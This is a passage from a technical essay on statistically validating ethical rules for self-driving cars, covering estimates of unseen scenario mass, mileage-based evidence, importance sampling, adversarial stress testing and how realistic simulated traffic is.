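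The estimate is slightly too high on average, because it describes a collection with one encounter fewer. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) summarises results that put this bias at no more than 0.02 percentage points for 10,000 encounters. Chance causes larger errors. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error for *n* encounters is at most about 0.62/*n*, which gives a typical error of 0.8 percentage points here. But the worst case involves a far larger unseen mass than 1.2%. If another 60 classes occurred exactly twice, the typical error would be about √(120 + 2 × 60)/10,000, or 0.15 percentage points.

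Lee and Böhme developed a search program that finds estimators with a roughly 20% lower mean squared error. But the choice of classes has a much larger effect on the estimate. If the tester divides the same 10,000 encounters more finely, by time of day and the car's speed, and 900 classes now occur only once, the estimate rises to 9% of encounters.

Both figures are correct for their own classes, so an unseen mass can be interpreted only with the list of classes used to calculate it. Standards leave that list largely open. ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of driving functions, makes scenario-based testing the accepted practice, but Birkemeyer and Schaefer point out in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* that it lacks detail on which scenarios to select. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes a similar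 point about ISO/PAS 8800, which requires well-defined coverage but leaves the boundaries between classes to other standards or to experts.

For an ethical rule, it makes sense to split a class when the difference could change what the car should do or how well its software interprets the scene. A lorry close behind or a wheelchair would justify a split, as would the time of day if darkness affects the cameras, but the street name would not. Testers could still arrive at different lists, but they would have a reason for each split that others can dispute.

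### Blind-spot mass

The unseen mass excludes any class seen even once, but one example is hardly enough to test a rule. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore defines blind-spot mass as the probability that the next situation belongs to a class with fewer than τ examples. When τ = 1, this equals the unseen mass.

The researchers then split overall accuracy into two parts. If the blind-spot mass is *B*,

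accuracy = (1 − *B*) × accuracy in well-supported classes + *B* × accuracy in the others

For example, if the give-way rule is right in 99% of encounters from well-supported classes and 80% of the others, and *B* is 9%, its overall accuracy is 97.3%. A test with only well-supported classes would give 99%.

Pal and colleagues applied the idea to wristband sensors that recognise activities such as walking and to 275 hospital admissions classified by diagnosis. They used no traffic data. In one wearable dataset, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the activity raised the number of distinct states from 14 to 78, and the blind-spot mass rose with it. The mass reached about 95% for τ = 5 with a still finer division of another wearable dataset, and was also about 95% in the hospital data.

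This match is weak evidence for Pal and colleagues' claim that the problem is general. The wearables figure depends on how finely they chose to divide the states, and 275 admissions is a small sample for a long list of diagnoses.

The results also do not use the Good–Turing estimate, despite the paper's subtitle. The researchers gave each state a probability equal to its share of the data, so a state that never occurred has a probability of zero, and the unseen mass is always 0%. The 95% is the share of the data that belongs to states with one to four examples, which is useful but does not estimate what is missing.

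The Good–Turing estimate could work for traffic, but only if the observations are independent. If a tester counts video frames instead of encounters, hardly any class occurs exactly once, and the estimated unseen mass falls to nearly zero. Counting several encounters from the same drive causes a milder version of the same problem.

The recordings must also come from the traffic in which the car will drive. Ten thousand encounters in Phoenix do not give the unseen mass for Boston, and an estimate from before electric scooters became common is of little use in a city full of them. The estimate also would not work on a dataset such as Waymo's WOD-E2E, because Waymo selected its scenes for being rare.

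Sorting errors can push the estimate in either direction. If software mistakenly puts 100 of the 10,000 encounters into separate classes that would otherwise be empty, the number of classes seen once rises from 120 to about 220, and the estimate rises from 1.2% to about 2.2%. If the software instead puts every strange encounter into the nearest common class, the estimate is too low, and the tester has no warning that anything is missing.

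### How many miles

Public debate about testing self-driving cars has often focused on how far they drive. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

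Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 400 years. That precision requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That was up from more than 220 million at the end of March, an increase of about four million miles a week. The total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes that no deaths occur and that the failure rate stays constant, and developers keep changing the software, which can change that rate.

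The evidence for an ethical rule depends on how many relevant conflicts those miles contain. The table below uses Waymo's mileage to calculate this number for conflicts of different rarity. It assumes that someone can find every conflict in the logs, and that the rule was always in use and never failed.

| Conflict occurs once per | Expected number in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound on the error rate, with 95% confidence | Time to collect 299 conflicts at 4 million miles a week |
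|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 2,713 | 0.11% | 7 to 8 weeks |
| 1 million miles | 271 | 1.1% | 17 months |
| 10 million miles | 27 | 10.5% | 14 years |
| 100 million miles | 2.7 | 63% (if three occur) | 143 years |

The 299 in the last column is the number of clean cases needed to bring the bound down to 1%. Driving on this scale can therefore provide good evidence about a conflict that occurs once per million miles, perhaps a wheelchair user waiting at a crossing while a lorry follows the car closely. It provides almost no evidence about a conflict that occurs once per 100 million miles, and there is a 7% chance that the cars have never encountered one.

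The totals also combine very different places. Of the 271.3 million miles, 92.1 million were in Phoenix and only 8.6 million in Atlanta. If a conflict depends on a local feature of Atlanta and occurs once per million miles there, the cars would have met it about nine times, and nine cases without a failure would give an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate. Waymo also notes that streets within a city vary in difficulty and that its mix of driving largely reflects where customers want to go.

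### What coverage a rule needs

Testers of an ethical rule should count its firings and conflicts, because mileage is a poor measure of either. A million motorway miles may not include a single firing of the give-way rule. Suppose a million miles in town include 4,000 firings, 40 involving a wheelchair user and three with a lorry close behind. If the car handles them all correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 0.07% overall, 7.2% for wheelchair users and 63% with a lorry behind. Reporting only the million miles, or only the 4,000 firings, would hide how little the tester knows about the last two groups.

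Testers also need people to watch the recordings and count how often a rule failed to fire when it should have for each group. A rule that never fires for wheelchair users produces no false alarms for them, so counting only false alarms would not reveal the failure.

A representative set of tests will not contain enough rare conflicts. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a child at the kerb and a lorry close behind, a representative set of 10,000 encounters has about one example. The tester needs many more, because an error in that situation could kill someone.

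Pal and colleagues propose weighting each class by its risk as well as its probability. Suppose a needless stop that annoys passengers has a weight of 1 and occurs in one encounter in 100, while the conflict with the child and the lorry has a weight of 1,000 and occurs in one in 10,000. The stop contributes 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to the total, and the conflict contributes 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1. The conflict therefore deserves more testing, although it is a hundred times rarer.

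The Good–Turing estimate can also take severity into account. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* describes a version that counts only "interesting" classes, which for an ethical rule could be those in which somebody might get hurt. If 20 of the 120 classes seen once are dangerous in this sense, the probability of meeting a new dangerous class is about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. A tester could also add up weights instead of counting classes. If 100 of the classes have a weight of 1, 18 have a weight of 10 and two have a weight of 100, the weighted unseen mass is (100 + 180 + 200)/10,000 = 0.048. The two heaviest classes account for over 40% of that total, so the result is very uncertain, but the tester can still use it to decide where to look.

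Choosing these weights is an ethical decision. Setting them only by frequency times severity would be a mistake, because a small group of people would then receive little testing just because it is small. Wheelchair users have the same claim as anyone else to a car that gives way. I think it is better to start with a minimum number of test cases for each such group, regardless of how often cars meet its members, and then distribute any further testing by risk. For a bound of 1%, that minimum is 299 independent clean cases.

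### If no list is ever complete

All these methods start from a list of classes, and no list is complete. Hauer and colleagues concede that someone can always invent another type of scenario, for example by adding a kangaroo. Since nobody knows the true number of classes, a sceptic might conclude that any coverage percentage is meaningless.

Testers do not need a complete list of scenario types if they can put an upper limit on the probability of meeting one outside it. Hauer and colleagues treat this as the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set. They add an imaginary type with a chosen probability to the known ones and simulate how many recorded scenarios it would take to see every type at least once.

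At 95% confidence, this takes about 3,000 scenarios if the imaginary type has a probability of one in 1,000, 30,000 if it is one in 10,000, and over 330,000 if it is one in 100,000. The known types can raise the number of scenarios needed. In an invented city distribution that already contained types with a probability of one in 10,000, it took 46,000 scenarios even when the imaginary type had a probability of one in 1,000.

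Finer lists need more data for the same reason. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to sort the highD recordings into catalogues of different sizes, and the coupon method to determine how much data each one needs. The paper describes a trade-off between how well the categories group similar scenes and how much data it takes to be confident that none is missing.

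The coupon method puts an upper bound on the probability of each missing type separately, but many small probabilities can add up to a large one. A thousand missing types, each with a probability of one in 100,000, would together make up 1% of traffic. The Good–Turing estimate instead measures the combined probability of all the missing types.

Testers can also finalize the list and then check it against new recordings. If 3,000 new, independent encounters all fit the list, testers can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of such encounters fall outside it. This works only if the sorting procedure can mark an encounter as fitting no category. The network that Roßberg and colleagues used assigns every scene to the closest existing category, so on its own it would put even the kangaroo into a familiar one.

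Surprises can cause harm even when they are unlikely. If 0.1% of encounters fall outside the list, a fleet with a million encounters a year will have about a thousand that nobody planned for. The rule set therefore needs a default for scenes that match no class, such as slowing down and leaving more room, and testers should check that default as carefully as any other rule.

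## Finding rare conflicts in simulation and estimating how often they occur

At Waymo's current mileage, collecting 299 examples of a conflict that occurs once per 10 million miles would take about 14 years. In a simulator, testers can create the same conflict as often as they like. They do this either to find situations in which a rule fails or to estimate how often it will fail on the road, and the two aims require different methods.

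### Fifty failures and no failure rate

In an overview of safety validation, the Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three goals: finding any sequence of events that leads to a failure (falsification), finding the most likely such sequence (most-likely failure analysis), and estimating the probability that any failure will occur (failure estimation).

Suppose a search program simulates 10,000 encounters and finds 50 in which the give-way rule fails. This 0.5% failure rate depends on the program as well as the rule, because the program picked encounters where it predicted the rule was likely to fail. A better program would have found more failures of the same rule.

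Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how likely each failure is on the road. If each of the 50 failures is a type of scene that occurs in one encounter in a billion, together they cause one failure in 20 million encounters, but if each occurs in one in 100,000, they cause one in 2,000. These totals are lower limits, because falsification usually covers a small part of the possible failures, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out. The 50 may also be near copies of a single scene, in which case the tester has found only one fault.

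*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) shows how much collision rates depend on the scenario generator. In simulated one-way traffic, its method raised three collision rates from 1.7%, 2.9% and 4.5% to 20%, 15% and 7.9%, respectively. The higher rates make testing more efficient, but none of the six figures estimates how often collisions happen on real roads.

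An estimate cannot replace a search either. A rule that fails once in a million encounters may fail every time a particular rare situation occurs, and researchers cannot identify that situation from the rate alone.

### Varying recordings and reconstructing crashes

The simplest way to make an edge case is to change a recording. A tester can turn one encounter with a woman at the kerb into 1,000 scenes by combining ten distances, ten speeds and ten gaps to the vehicle behind. The scenes stay close to real traffic, but the other road users may still follow their recorded paths. If the car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, a replayed lorry behind it will drive straight through it.

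Crash reports provide conflicts that ordinary recordings lack. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to turn one report into thousands of simulated variants, which differ in surroundings, behaviour and timing but remain consistent with the original crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) instead starts from the current scene, retrieves information about real crashes in similar settings, and uses it to guide the simulated traffic.

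Thousands of variants of one crash add little to the range of situations covered. Crash reports also mostly describe mistakes by human drivers, and a self-driving car may make mistakes that no human would.

### Adaptive stress testing at a pedestrian crossing

In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the other road users to find the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at up to 25 miles per hour. At each time step, the program chose the pedestrians' acceleration and the size of the errors in the car's sensor readings. The car's software kept a safe distance from the nearest pedestrian in the road and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

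The program was trained to maximise its score. It lost points at each step for unusual choices, so it lost more points when the pedestrian swerved than when the pedestrian walked straight on. If the run ended without a collision, it lost another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. It therefore learned to cause a collision with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

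In two of the three scenarios, the collision was the pedestrian's fault, because a pedestrian turned towards the car. In the other, the pedestrian started further from the road and walked across almost normally, and the car hit them because it did not account for anyone outside the road. In terms of the give-way rule, this is a case where the rule fails to fire because it lacks a predicate. This collision was also by far the most likely of the three, with a score of −1.7 compared with −62 and −52.

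Koren and colleagues compared two learning methods, a neural network and a tree search, and report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulation steps. Their table supports this for two scenarios, but not for the one where the car was at fault. In that scenario, the network needed 800,000 steps and the tree search 1.85 million. The researchers multiplied the tree-search figures by 100 to represent repeated runs, so a single search needed only 18,500 steps.

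Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to return collisions that the car could not have avoided, and to repeat the same kind. When they added knowledge about driving to the scoring, the search found a wider range of failures. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible.

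A search that tests an ethical rule can target any violation of the rule, not only collisions. If a tester counts every violation of the give-way rule as a failure, the search will also find cases in which the car fails to give way to a pedestrian but hits no one.

How likely a failure seems depends on how pedestrians are modeled. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians on average keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction, whatever the car does. A more realistic model could rank the failures differently.

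### Language models and world models

Newer generators learn from recordings how traffic moves and then steer it towards a conflict. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a written description into a temporal-logic formula that defines what each road user must do. Another program then changes an existing scene as little as possible to satisfy the formula. The car under test may react only once the danger is observable, and a separate check confirms that it could still avoid a collision.

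In 400 attempts to create cut-ins and braking vehicles, 71% of the results were valid, compared with 57% for the best hand-weighted method. Starting from written descriptions, the system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could express. But across six language models, only 152 of 698 attempts (22%) produced a valid scenario. When a language model wrote program code instead of a formula, 100 of 698 attempts (14%) did.

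The system is weaker at generating scenes in which pedestrians or cyclists cross the road, which are the scenes most needed to test the give-way rule. On one dataset, only 15% of its attempts at these scenes were valid. One planner failed 20 percentage points more often in the generated crossing scenes than in the originals, but this estimate comes from 11 scenes, and its margin of error runs from −2 to +57 points.

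Zeng and colleagues can also control how hard a scenario is by setting the minimum deceleration the car would need at the moment it is allowed to react. When they set this to 4 metres per second squared in 64 scenes with a braking vehicle, the failure rate of a program called Flow Planner rose from 13% to 42%. The planner itself had not changed, so its failure rate depends as much on the difficulty setting as on the planner.

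*CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will develop. Road layout and crash statistics determine which vehicle will cause the conflict and by what manoeuvre. That choice stays fixed while the vehicle adapts its movements to the self-driving car. This is useful for testing a rule, because a generator that can change its plan may produce a different conflict from the one the tester asked for.

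Jing and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations with four generators and five planners. On nuPlan scenes with learned planners, the chosen vehicle hit the self-driving car in 34.5% of runs, the same rate as with an older generator, SAFE-SIM. But it hit other vehicles in 10.5% of runs, compared with 20% for SAFE-SIM.

World models can also simulate how pedestrians and riders respond to the car, whereas nuPlan's pedestrians and cyclists don't respond to it. *Apollo World* (2026) generates camera images and laser-sensor readings in which other road users react. In one example, the car slows almost to a stop, and the rider of a two-wheeler backs up as the car approaches. A tester could use such a model to see what happens when a pedestrian notices the car slowing and decides to cross.

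### Aiming the search at the give-way rule

A search for collisions may miss the scenarios where an ethical rule's verdict changes. The tester can target these scenarios by pushing each condition to its threshold, making two rules conflict, and removing the assumption behind an exception.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, its comfort limit is 2 metres per second squared, and a lorry is following at the same speed, 5 metres behind. The car brakes at a rate *a*. The lorry driver reacts after *r* seconds and then brakes at a rate *b*. During the reaction time, the gap shrinks by *ar*²/2 and the lorry becomes faster than the car by *ar*. While the lorry sheds that extra speed, the gap shrinks by another (*ar*)²/2(*b* − *a*). The total loss is

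*abr*² / 2(*b* − *a*)

as long as the lorry has slowed to the car's speed before the car stops, which it does in all four scenes below (or would do, if it did not hit the car first).

| Scene | Car brakes at (m/s²) | Lorry driver reacts after | Lorry brakes at (m/s²) | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman waiting 40 metres ahead | 1.25 | 1.5 s | 4 | 2.0 m |
| Woman waiting 25 metres ahead | 2 | 1.5 s | 4 | 4.5 m |
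| The same, with a heavily loaded lorry | 2 | 1.5 s | 3 | 6.8 m |
| The same, with a slower driver | 2 | 2 s | 4 | 8.0 m |

The search first moves the woman from 40 metres to 25, the shortest distance at which the give-way rule still applies. The lorry then stops with half a metre to spare. The search can also bring *PedestrianWaiting* to its threshold, for example by simulating someone who stands at the kerb looking at a phone.

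Next, the search varies the lorry. In the last two scenes, the lorry hits the car although both of the rule's conditions are met. The rule accounts only for whether stopping is comfortable for the passengers, and it needs a condition about the traffic behind. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that an assessment has to cover whether hard braking could cause a rear-end collision.

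One remedy is to give the lorry rule priority over the give-way rule. When a lorry is too close, the car would then brake only for an imminent collision and not to give way, on the assumption that braking would make the lorry hit it.

The tester can remove that assumption by keeping the lorry at 5 metres and moving the woman back to 40. The car can now stop gently with the lorry still 3 metres behind it, but under the exception it would needlessly drive past her. A better exception would depend on how much of the gap the car would lose by braking, not just on whether a lorry is close.

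### Importance sampling

These scenes show that the give-way rule can fail, but not how often. The direct way to estimate this is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the failures. If a failure has probability *p* in each encounter, the relative standard error of the estimate after *n* encounters is about 1/√(*np*). Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 failures, so estimating the frequency of a one-in-a-million failure takes about 100 million simulated encounters.

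Importance sampling needs far fewer runs, because the simulator draws rare events more often than they really occur and then corrects for it. If a scene *x* has a true probability *p*(*x*) and the simulator draws it with probability *q*(*x*), a failure in that scene counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. The correction works because the two *q*(*x*) cancel in the average:

Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

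Here *f*(*x*) is 1 if the rule fails in the scene and 0 otherwise, so the right-hand side is the true failure rate.

Suppose the rule fails whenever a heavy lorry is close behind and a pedestrian reaches the kerb just over 25 metres ahead. Each of these happens in one encounter in 1,000, and they are independent, so they coincide in one in a million. The simulator draws each of them in one run in ten, and therefore both in one run in 100. Each failure then has a weight of

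(0.001/0.1) × (0.001/0.1) = 0.0001

In 10,000 runs the tester can expect 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001, so they add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the correct rate of one in a million. When every failure has the same weight, the relative standard error is √((1 − *q*)/*nq*), where *n* is the number of runs and *q* is the share that fail. For *q* = 0.01, a relative standard error of 10% takes 9,900 runs instead of 100 million.

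The estimate is accurate only if the weights are correct. Suppose lorries follow closely ten times as often where pedestrians are waiting, because both are common in busy shopping streets. The true probability is then one in 100,000, and the correct weight is 0.001. A tester who multiplies the two separate probabilities still gets one in a million, with a standard error of 10%. More runs would reduce the standard error but wouldn't correct the estimate.

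The estimate can also go wrong if the simulator seldom draws some kind of failure. Suppose the rule has a second fault that also causes a failure once in a million encounters, but the tester does not know about it and the simulator draws it at its natural rate. There is a 99% chance that it will not appear in 10,000 runs, in which case the tester will report about half the true failure rate. If it does appear, it has a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to about 100 in a million. The method is right on average, but a tester who uses it once will almost certainly get a figure that is too low. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that such an underestimate can go undetected because the measured error also looks small.

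The ideal simulator would draw only failures, in proportion to their true probabilities. Nobody can build it, because that would require knowing the failure rate in advance, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains. Testers can approximate it by learning from many examples of failures, which a search can supply. The approximation gets harder as the number of variables grows. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the variance of the failure-rate estimate grows roughly exponentially with that number unless the sampling is well designed.

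### Dense reinforcement learning and its successors

A drive with dozens of vehicles, each making a decision ten times a second, has a huge number of variables. Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by changing very few of those decisions (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). In their simulated traffic, all vehicles normally behave like recorded human drivers. At critical moments, the most dangerous vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre with a probability set by a neural network.

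Crashes are so rare that the network would learn almost nothing from complete drives. The researchers therefore trained it only on moments when a crash was possible, which is what "dense" means. In a demonstration on a three-lane motorway, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. An ordinary learning program made no progress on the same task.

In that demonstration, the network was trained only to find crashes and earned 20 points for each one. To estimate the crash rate, Feng and colleagues instead trained it with a score that rewarded low variance in the weighted estimate. They then counted the tests needed to estimate the rate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

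| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

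The real car drove on an empty track and reacted to simulated vehicles. These ratios count only tests, not the computing needed to train the traffic. With only 117 or 156 tests, a type of failure that the trained traffic rarely causes would probably not appear.

On the 400-metre motorway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the tests with trained traffic, but once in 6.3 million tests with ordinary traffic. Without the weights, the estimate would have been about 20,000 times too high. Feng and colleagues also tried a version in which the network learned from the traffic it was steering. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the weighted estimate came out too low, so a generator that produces more crashes is not necessarily better for estimating their rate.

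Some of the same researchers have since built the method into a simulator, *TeraSim* (2025), and a two-part test for self-driving cars. In one part, Liu and colleagues present the car with set scenarios, and in the other they estimate its crash rate in continuous traffic. To make the simulated crashes realistic, they let simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle and adjusted how often each kind of mistake occurs. The simulated crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

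Even if the total matches, the weights for a particular conflict, such as a lorry close behind the car when a pedestrian is waiting, may still be wrong. Outsiders would also find the weights hard to check, because the formula that Liu and colleagues print for the sampling probabilities cannot be the one their software used. It takes shares that already add up to 1 and multiplies them by 3,000.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applied both parts to Autoware, an open-source driving program. Autoware was given the true positions of all objects, so the results concern its decisions and not its perception. In about 3,500 simulated laps of a test route, it had an estimated three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Some crashes occurred in roundabouts, where Autoware had priority and did not respond to an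 aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path. Autoware was following the right-of-way rule, but it needed an exception for drivers who break that rule.

Autoware passed six of the 14 sets of scenarios. It hit no pedestrians in 150 runs at a marked crossing, but when the pedestrian crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 78 of 99 runs (79%). That difference is worth investigating, but the 79% doesn't estimate how often Autoware would hit pedestrians on real roads, because Liu and colleagues deliberately tested more of the risky cases. The crash rate doesn't provide that estimate either, because in their method another vehicle always provokes the conflict.

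### Scenes that could never happen

Generated scenes are often unrealistic, which may make their failures seem irrelevant. When Jing and colleagues tested learned planners on nuScenes, the vehicle that caused the conflict was partly off the road about 24% of the time. In other generated scenes, the self-driving car has no way to avoid a crash.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a generator puts a lorry 10 centimetres behind the car at 10 metres per second, with a woman waiting 30 metres ahead. No lorry driver could hold that gap, but the scene still exposes the conflict between the give-way rule and the lorry rule, which also arises when the lorry is 5 metres behind. An impossible scene can test a rule's logic, but it adds nothing to the failure rate because its true probability, and therefore its weight, is zero.

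Some contradictions occur only in impossible scenes, and changing the rule to fix them could make it worse in real ones. The tester should therefore make the scene more plausible step by step, for example by moving a lorry further back, and check whether the contradiction remains.

Liu and colleagues exclude unavoidable crashes from their set scenarios, which is sensible for testing whether a car can avoid a collision. But a rule about whom to protect when a crash is unavoidable applies only in those scenes, so a tester of such a rule has to keep them and judge the car's actions instead of whether it crashed.

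## When a result from simulation counts as evidence

A simulated failure rate can be wrong even with the right weights, because simulated lorries and pedestrians may not behave like real ones. A simulator is credible for a particular use if its errors are too small to change the answer to the tester's question. The same simulator may be good enough to predict a car's braking distance, but not how a pedestrian reacts when a car slows down, pauses and rolls forward again.

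How accurate the simulation must be depends on the scene. When the woman stands 25 metres ahead and a lorry follows 5 metres behind, the lorry stops with half a metre to spare if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If a real lorry brakes at only 3.6, the gap shrinks by 5.06 metres and the lorry hits the car. A 10% error in the simulated braking therefore reverses the result. When the woman stands 40 metres ahead, the same error changes the gap by about 10 centimetres, which hardly matters.

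Simulated sensors can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the simulated camera detects the woman when she is 28 metres away, but a real one takes half a second longer. At 10 metres per second, the car is then only 23 metres from her, which is too close for a comfortable stop, so the give-way rule fires in the simulator but not on the road. A 2024 trade feature in Autonomous Vehicle International lists sensor models, weather, materials, complex road layouts and traffic behaviour among the things that need improvement.

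How often the simulated lorries follow too closely matters only if the tester wants to estimate a failure rate, not just find out whether the rule can fail.

### Replayed traffic

The behaviour of other road users is the hardest part of a simulation to get right, and replayed traffic does not react to the car under test. Suppose the recorded driver went past the woman at 10 metres per second with the lorry 5 metres behind. If the car under test brakes for her at 2 metres per second squared, the replayed lorry keeps its speed and hits the car after 2.2 seconds, although an attentive lorry driver would have stopped in time. The simulation therefore records a rear-end collision for a car that applies the rule correctly and no collision for a car that ignores the woman.

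Replay therefore favours whatever the recorded driver did. Changing the traffic can reverse the result of a comparison, as it did for FLoRA and the expert rules near vulnerable road users. But replay is good enough for checking whether a rule fires, because that depends on what happened before the car departed from the recording.

### Drivers who follow a formula

A simulator can instead model each driver with a formula, such as one that slows the vehicle as the gap ahead closes. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, tested SUMO, a widely used simulator of this kind. SUMO has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while the best learned models have up to ten million. Its traffic was less realistic than that of the leading learned models over eight seconds but more stable over a minute, with few collisions or departures from the road. In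 the learned models, small errors accumulated over the minute until vehicles collided, left the road or used the wrong lanes.

Eight seconds is enough to cover one encounter at a crossing, but not a car waiting behind a cyclist until it can overtake safely. SUMO may be the better choice for longer scenes like this.

Formulas for simulated drivers leave out much of the behaviour that matters when testing an ethical rule. A simulated driver that always keeps a safe gap never glances at a phone, so using that formula to simulate a lorry driver would make the give-way rule look safer than it is. The simulated driver also wouldn't wave a pedestrian across or edge forward to discourage one from crossing.

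### How realistic are learned road users?

Learned models imitate recorded road users and react to the scene. The usual measure of their realism comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, entrants receive one second of recorded movement and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for every car, pedestrian and cyclist present. Only one future was recorded, so the score depends on how probable that future is among the simulated ones. If the recorded driver slowed to walking pace and eight of the 32 simulated drivers did the same, the likelihood of that speed is about 0.25. The overall score is a weighted average over ten features of movement, interaction and position on the map.

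There is no formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit to the leaderboards (Waymo, *Challenges*). *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares results under the 2025 version of the score.

| Simulated traffic | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same speed and direction | 0.399 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.699 |
| SceneDiffuser | 0.703 |
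| CNeVA (Lu and colleagues' own model) | 0.715 |
| VBD | 0.720 |
| TrajTok | 0.785 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.786 |
| The recording itself | 0.833 |

The best models score close to the recording, but traffic in which nobody brakes or turns gets almost half the recording's score.

A high score is also weak evidence of giving way. None of the ten features measures yielding, and time to collision is scored only for vehicles. Cornelisse found in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that the scoring code doesn't account for when things happen. A driver who slows down before a crossing has the same distribution of speeds as one who slows equally after it, though only the first has given way.

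Collisions and departures from the road make up half of the score, and Cornelisse showed that the score treats them oddly. In recordings without either, a simulated driver who collided once in each of the 32 simulated futures scored 0.57 instead of 0.82, while one who collided at every moment of a single future lost almost nothing. Cornelisse also removed all collisions and road departures, most of which were probably labelling errors, from 5,000 uncleaned recordings without changing any movements. The resulting faultless driver scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

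A driving model that scores higher for realism can be less safe. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained purely on human driving scored 0.755 for realism and one trained mainly by practising in simulation scored 0.725, but the first model collided more often. The challenge also scores only selected road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a check on all moving road users, because a simulator can do well on the selected ones while simulating the others badly.

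### A car the traffic does not control

In the challenge, the entrant's software moves every road user, including the self-driving car, but in a test of an ethical rule, the car follows its own software and the simulated traffic must react to it. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Beyond Simulation* by replaying the real path of the car that recorded each scene while a learned model controlled every other road user.

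In one scene, the recorded car stops at a yellow light and the simulated driver behind runs into it. When the model controlled both cars, it sent the front one through the junction without slowing. A tester who used this simulated traffic would conclude that stopping at yellow lights is dangerous.

| Model | Realism score | Scenes in which the uncontrolled car made the traffic clearly worse |
|---|---|---|
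| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

"Clearly worse" means realism fell by more than 0.05. GUMP had a higher realism score than TrafficBots but failed this test twice as often. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's success to its training on recorded movements, whereas the other two models learned from scenes where they controlled every road user. When the researchers retrained TrafficBots with about one in ten road users following their recorded movements, the model's failure rate fell to 7.2% and its realism score barely changed.

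This is still a mild test because the uncontrolled car drove as a human had driven in the same scene. A car that stops for a woman the human driver passed may surprise other drivers more. Testers should therefore repeat the check with the car and rule they want to test.

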